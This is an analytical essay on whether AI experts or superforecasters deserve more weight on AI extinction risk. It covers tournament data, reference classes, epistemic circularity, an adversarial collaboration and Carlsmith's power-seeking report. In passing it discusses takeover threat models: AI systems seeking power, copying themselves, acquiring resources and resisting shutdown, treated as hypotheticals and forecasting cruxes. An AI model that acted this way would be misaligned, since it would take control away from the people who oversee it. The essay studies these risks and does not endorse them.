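But revenue is weak evidence for preferring experts to superforecasters, because the AI Digest's readers, the AI Futures Project and even Anthropic underestimated it too. Revenue is a good reason to raise both groups' forecasts of AI's commercial success. But it follows fairly directly from what AI can do, so it is weaker evidence about unemployment or legislation, which depend on the decisions of more people and institutions.

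### Forecasts of extinction

The two groups disagreed most about catastrophe. Hadshar gives the medians for the XPT's 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

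Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Some online discussions give the experts' figure for extinction by 2100 as 3.9%. The correct median is 3%, which also appears in The Economist's account of the tournament, quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

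Events will never settle which group was right. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that will be almost no evidence for the superforecasters, because the probability they gave survival was only 1.03 times the experts' (0.9962 / 0.97).

Accuracy on benchmarks could still matter indirectly, by showing who understands how capable AI will become. But a survey after the tournament suggests that different expectations about AI's capabilities explain little of the disagreement about risk. When participants were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts who did. The gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later study of 22 people, too, the two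 sides nearly agreed about the technology but disagreed about the risk.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how AI and people would behave. XPT participants argued over whether governments would keep AI away from critical systems, whether an AI would try to prevent people from shutting it down, and why it would bother to hunt down people in remote places. Forecasters who predicted MATH scores well have little advantage on these questions.

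### Short-run accuracy and long-run opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can therefore claim that the XPT's best short-term forecasters agreed with them.

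Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, despite the zero correlation. Nobody knows the right answers for 2100, so the institute could compare accuracy only with people's opinions about them. If skill does carry over and the true risk is near the middle of the participants' estimates, the best forecasters would gather around the middle from both sides, and the correlation would still be zero. A more informative test would be whether the most accurate quarter of participants agreed with one another more than the least accurate quarter did.

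Only four of the 38 questions concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, so the overall scores could easily have hidden a link between accuracy on those four and opinions about AI risk. The result also can't rule out a weak relationship, because even with all 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Luck in the short-term scores would also make any real correlation look weaker. If luck caused half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14.

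Another measure seems to favour the sceptics. Hadshar reports that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among AI experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. But the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. It is also unknown whether people who predict others' forecasts well are more accurate about events decades away.

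Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when there is little risk that the result will embarrass them. That may be right, but someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to expect anything unusual in 2024.

Two other findings suggest that estimates of extinction risk depend on more than knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons, so some people may be more inclined to expect disaster. And when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the wording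 would have affected the XPT's participants less, because the experts had mostly considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

If a benchmark record carries over only partly to other questions, a reader can discount it by raising its likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. At 1 the record counts in full, and at 0 it doesn't count at all. The table starts with 20% of the weight on experts and uses a likelihood ratio of 4 in their favor, which gives the two groups equal weight if the record counts in full.

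| How far the record carries over | Likelihood ratio | Weight on experts | Blended forecast of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 1 | 20% | 0.9% |
| Slightly (0.1) | 1.15 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Half (0.5) | 2 | 33% | 1.3% |
| Fully (1) | 4 | 50% | 1.7% |

The right power is a matter of judgement. Something close to 1 seems reasonable for AI's abilities over the next few years, perhaps a half for its commercial use, and close to 0 for extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the use of track records for long-range questions an open problem and recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away. If those tournaments also covered laws and jobs, they would show how often people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast the other questions well.

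### A new technology or a more capable species

Larsen objects that superforecasters get their base rate for extinction by comparing AI with other new technologies, when AI is more like a new and more intelligent species.

The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) why disputes like this are hard to settle. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we use. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons has one chance of reaching 80 as a smoker and another as a runner. Hájek argues that this problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thinks probabilities are always relative to some condition, so the two numbers don't contradict each other, but an insurer still has to decide which to use.

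In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected possible base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes one uses and how one combines them.

No technology has caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids an estimate of zero by starting from a prior that averages 50% and updating it on each threatening invention that people survived. After n of these, the estimated risk of extinction from the next one is 1 / (2n + 2). Counting nine broad categories of threatening invention gives 5%, while counting about 80 individual inventions gives 0.6%.

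For species, Freitas-Groff starts with the roughly half of large animal species that died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only member of the class, the base rate is 50%. Including the other seven species of great ape, which don't seem to have driven anything extinct, lowers the average to 6%. Including all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

| Class | What it contains | Base rate for extinction |
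|---|---|---|
| New technology | Threatening inventions, counted one by one | 0.6% |
| New technology | Threatening inventions, grouped into categories | 5% |
| More capable species | All primates | 0.1% |
| More capable species | Great apes | 6% |
| More capable species | Humans only | 50% |

The ranges for the two classes overlap, so calling AI a technology or a species doesn't settle the answer. Someone could defend either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% using only species. The answer depends mostly on which members of a class one counts. People who say that new technologies hardly ever threaten extinction are thinking of inventions in general, and counting 1,000 of them would give 0.05%. Those who compare AI to a new species are usually thinking of humans, which gives 50%. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 before anyone considers evidence about AI itself.

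Mixing the classes doesn't remove the problem. If a reader gives 99% of the weight to individual inventions and 1% to humans, the estimate is 1.1%. Raising the weight on humans to 10% raises the estimate to 5.5%. That increase is larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts, and it would be hard to show that either weight was wrong.

A good reference class contains cases that share the causes of the outcome. The argument for the species class is that most reasons for fearing AI are about intelligence in general. An intelligent being with almost any goal has some reason to acquire resources and protect itself. If that is true of AI, it should be true of animals too, and how humans treated other species is relevant evidence. One objection is that humans exterminated animals through hunting and disease, which may have no parallel in AI. Another is that the animals had no part in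 designing humans. Freitas-Groff answers the first objection by treating hunting and disease as examples of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. Freitas-Groff also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. An advantage in intelligence may have to be very large, or of a particular kind, before it matters.

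The argument for classing AI with other technologies is simpler, because people design it, sell it and can regulate it, as they do with other inventions. But earlier inventions had no goals of their own, so our having survived them is weak evidence about the danger that most worries people. That evidence is also biased, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

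One traditional rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. This works for insurers, who have statistics on smokers of a certain age. For AI, the narrow class of species that came to dominate the world has only one member, and the wider classes leave out the feature people disagree about.

A more promising approach is to ask which class better predicts things we can observe sooner. If AI is like earlier technologies, it should rarely do anything important that its users didn't ask for. If it is like a more capable species, systems should, as they improve, try more often to gain resources or avoid being shut down. Forecasters could write down in advance how likely each observation would be under each class. For example, if a behavior is 60% likely under the species class and 20% likely under the technology class, observing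 it would raise a forecaster's weight on the species class from 10% to 25%.

The base rate depends on the outcome being predicted as well as the reference class. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%, far higher than those for extinction. Humans use about half of the world's land, but many of the species they took it from still exist. So someone who accepts a low base rate for extinction could still expect people to lose control of much of what they have now.

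## Whether it is circular to judge forecasters by one's own view of AI

One of Larsen's reasons for not deferring to superforecasters on AI is that their arguments seem weak. Birnbaum objected that they seem weak only by Larsen's own standards for reasoning about AI, which superforecasters dispute. In Birnbaum's words, Larsen was "partially bootstrapping" from those beliefs to dismiss theirs. (The statistical method called bootstrapping, which resamples data to estimate uncertainty, is unrelated.)

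Larsen agreed with the description but denied that the reasoning was circular. One of Larsen's reasons for deferring to someone is that their arguments are correct, and people can only assess arguments with their own judgement. If the arguments seem wrong, that reason does not apply, whether or not the others do.

Larsen is right that disagreement can count against an adviser, but it should also make us less confident in our own view. Suppose you are 80% confident of some claim about AI, and an adviser says it is false. Before hearing this, you thought the adviser was equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the disagreement lowers the chance that the adviser is a good judge from 50% to 34%. It also lowers your confidence in the claim from 80% to 63%, so it would be a mistake to trust the adviser less but stay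 at 80%.

Larsen holds that superforecasters' views should be "basically no update". That would be right if superforecasters did no better than chance on disputed AI questions, but Larsen needs evidence of this from outside the dispute.

### Sources that check themselves

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the basic problem in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without ever having tested it. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does this every day, whatever the reading, and after ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. But she has no other evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, so a broken gauge would have had the same record.

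Another philosopher, Stewart Cohen, called the knowledge Roxanne seems to gain "easy knowledge". In one of Cohen's examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it isn't a white table under red lights, though they would have reasoned the same way if it were one.

We could avoid easy knowledge by refusing to trust any source until we know it is reliable. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* warns that this rule can lead to radical scepticism, since we would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. Someone who followed it could not assess any argument about AI, including Birnbaum's. So the objection has to be that some of Larsen's checks would give the same result even if Larsen were wrong about AI, not that Larsen uses personal judgement at all.

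Common criticisms of forecasters differ in this respect:

| Criticism of a forecaster | Does it depend on the critic being right about AI? |
|---|---|
| They expect less from AI than the critic does | Entirely |
| They compare AI with the wrong past cases | Mostly |
| They don't know the main arguments | Only in deciding which arguments are the main ones |
| Their probabilities contradict one another | No |
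| Their dated predictions failed | Only in deciding which predictions count |

Larsen's complaint that superforecasters treat AI as an ordinary new technology is of the second kind, so it isn't independent evidence that they are unreliable. The complaint that they underestimated benchmark scores is of the last kind, because superforecasters have to accept the scores even if they question how much benchmarks matter.

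### Judging an adviser independently

The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen have argued that when someone disagrees with you, you should judge how reliable they are without using the reasoning behind your own side of the dispute. That rule would prevent this kind of circularity.

In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first can't reasonably dismiss $45 just because it differs from $43, since the second could dismiss $43 on the same grounds. Before doing the sum, each would have thought the other just as likely to be right, so they should now take both answers equally seriously. But if the second had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reject it, because both would have agreed beforehand that such an answer must be a mistake.

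To follow the rule, Larsen would have to set aside the disputed arguments about AI and ask how often each side tends to be right when specialists and superforecasters disagree. But this may leave too little to judge by. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about almost every related moral question. Once Ann sets aside everything in dispute, she has no way to judge Beth's reliability. Elga thinks Ann therefore doesn't have to treat Beth as an equal. But Ann also has no independent reason to trust herself more than Beth.

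Anyone can look up how accurately both groups predicted benchmark scores in earlier years, so their forecasts of next year's scores are more like the restaurant bill. Forecasts of extinction are more like the abortion dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what counts as good evidence.

### Evidence that a novice can use

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) distinguishes experts judging one another from novices who have to choose between experts. Experts can use "direct calibration", which means judging others by comparing their opinions with one's own, as Larsen did with superforecasters. Novices can't, because they have no opinions on the subject that they trust. A novice who repeats Larsen's verdict on superforecasters' arguments has already chosen to defer to Larsen.

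Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that novices can use instead. The first is the arguments themselves. Most of the claims in an expert's argument are "esoteric", which means a novice can't check them, but a novice can still follow how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Quick, polished replies are a poorer sign, because people can learn to debate well without knowing much. The former Metaculus employee described forecasters who had no answer to the case for transformative AI, which by this standard favours the experts. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people did have answers.

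A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns that this count may be weak evidence, as when a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's argument assumes agreement adds nothing when people haven't reached their opinions independently, and that this isn't always true. If 100 engineers each decide to follow the same colleague, their choice is some evidence that the colleague is good, even if they then all repeat one opinion. But AI safety staff read many of the same essays, and superforecasters share forums, so counting how many people agree doesn't help much with either group.

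Goldman's third kind of evidence is how other experts rate the two, including through formal qualifications. He treats a qualification as a form of agreement, because examiners give it to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone knows the field, but not that they can forecast it. The title of superforecaster is unusual because people earn it by forecasting accurately, though on other subjects.

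The fourth consideration is the forecasters' interests and biases. Company leaders benefit from excitement about AI, and safety staff have built careers on the belief that it is dangerous. Superforecasters have less at stake, although they would lose some prestige if their usual methods failed on the most important technology of the time. This makes superforecasters look somewhat more trustworthy, but experts' incentives should have made their forecasts of AI progress too high, and most of those forecasts were too low.

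The last kind is past record, which is the most useful for AI. Few novices in 2022 could have judged whether a language model would soon solve Olympiad problems, but in July 2025 anyone could read that two had reached the gold-medal standard. Experts forecast AI capabilities better than superforecasters in 2022, and neither group has clearly done better since then.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) expresses doubt that novices who try to choose between conflicting experts will reliably end up with better justified beliefs. On AI, this doubt seems right for the first four kinds of evidence, which are weak or point in different directions. But the paper is too pessimistic about past records, at least for questions that resolve within a few years.

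### Superforecasters' own assumptions

The bootstrapping objection also applies to superforecasters who dismiss AI experts. Choosing new technologies as the reference class for AI is a contested judgement about what AI is like. The view that long theoretical arguments are usually wrong is also a contested judgement.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study of 22 people in full. One participant noticed that the two sides multiply probabilities in opposite directions. Sceptics list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while people who are worried about AI list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five steps with a 50% chance each, the sceptic concludes that extinction has about a 3% chance and the worried person concludes that survival has about a 3% chance, because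 they disagree about what happens by default.

A defender of superforecasters could answer that tournaments have tested the assumption that things usually change slowly, while nobody has tested the long arguments about AI. This favors superforecasters on world affairs, but forecasters have also relied on that assumption for AI benchmarks, where it did badly. Neither side starts from a neutral position, so they need evidence that both accept.

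Forecasts that resolve by a set date are the clearest evidence of this kind, because a superforecaster and an AI researcher can agree on whether a model scored 50% on MATH even if they agree on little else. For risks decades away, opponents can at least try to agree in advance on which nearer events should change their minds.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It chose both groups because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent superforecasters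 or experts in general.

Over eight weeks, the participants debated online, and the sceptics read the main arguments for worrying about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

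The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six attributed the change to growing attention to AI from governments and the public, so the debate itself may have changed forecasts by even less than these amounts.

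At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did, but they still disagreed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they share the same priors and their current beliefs are common knowledge. The two groups seem to have had different priors, in which case the theorem doesn't apply here.

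Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the others said it was complicated.

### Questions that could settle the dispute

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 "cruxes", mostly events by 2030 that might change people's forecasts of catastrophe. For the most promising, everyone estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in real-world conditions.

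The study works through the numbers for one pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points (the study gives 21.5), roughly one point smaller than now. The gap shrinks if METR finds nothing, because Yael becomes less worried, but it will widen if METR does find these abilities.

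The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% would be inconsistent to give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So we shouldn't expect near-term evidence to close most of the gap, even if the concerned group is right.

Several of the questions also measured how much each group trusted the other:

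| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 25% | 1% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% |

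For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among people like themselves. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. If superforecasters became worried, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such changes as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but each side expected good evidence to persuade mainly the people whose reasoning it already trusted. This is Goldman's direct calibration, and superforecasters do it as much as Larsen does.

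Two of the events in the table have since happened or become more likely. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mathematics question should resolve as "yes". The sceptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group did, the opposite of what the XPT's results on AI would suggest. But people made these forecasts in about ten minutes, and neither group thought the event would be much evidence about catastrophe. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

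AI has also become roughly as good as superforecasters at forecasting. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) expects to see within a year or two whether AI levels off near the best humans or far surpasses them. The study's question is about a 100-question contest in 2030, so it is still open. A "yes" would favour the concerned group by a factor of about 1.7, almost cancelling the factor of 2 the sceptics gained on mathematics.

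The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low human well-being. The median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and forecasts for specific dates can test at least the early part of the concerned group's timeline.

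### Superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report

Readers can judge some superforecasters' arguments for themselves. Good Judgment's website links to 17 superforecasters' reviews of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Some of the reviewers are reportedly AI experts. A participant in the exchange with Larsen recommended the reviews as a substitute for meeting a superforecaster.

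Carlsmith's report suits this purpose because it divides the risk by 2070 into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and pursues goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% |
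| This grows until humanity has lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A reviewer who accepted every number except the fourth, and put that at 5%, would get 0.4%. A reader would then know that the two disagreed only about that step and could concentrate on the reasons given for it. The reader could also check whether the reviewer's probabilities multiply to their overall estimate, and whether the reviewer responds to Carlsmith's reasons or only states a different conclusion. The reader can do all of this without having an opinion about how dangerous AI is.

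Deciding whether the reasons are good is harder. One participant in the exchange thought something in the superforecasters' answers on the fourth step was "obviously crazy". By Christensen's rule, a reader can dismiss an answer as crazy only if both sides would have agreed beforehand that it had to be a mistake, as with the $450 share of the bill. Otherwise, the reader is again judging the forecaster by a disputed view of AI. But if a reviewer gave a low number because AI supposedly couldn't do something, readers can check whether AI has done it since.
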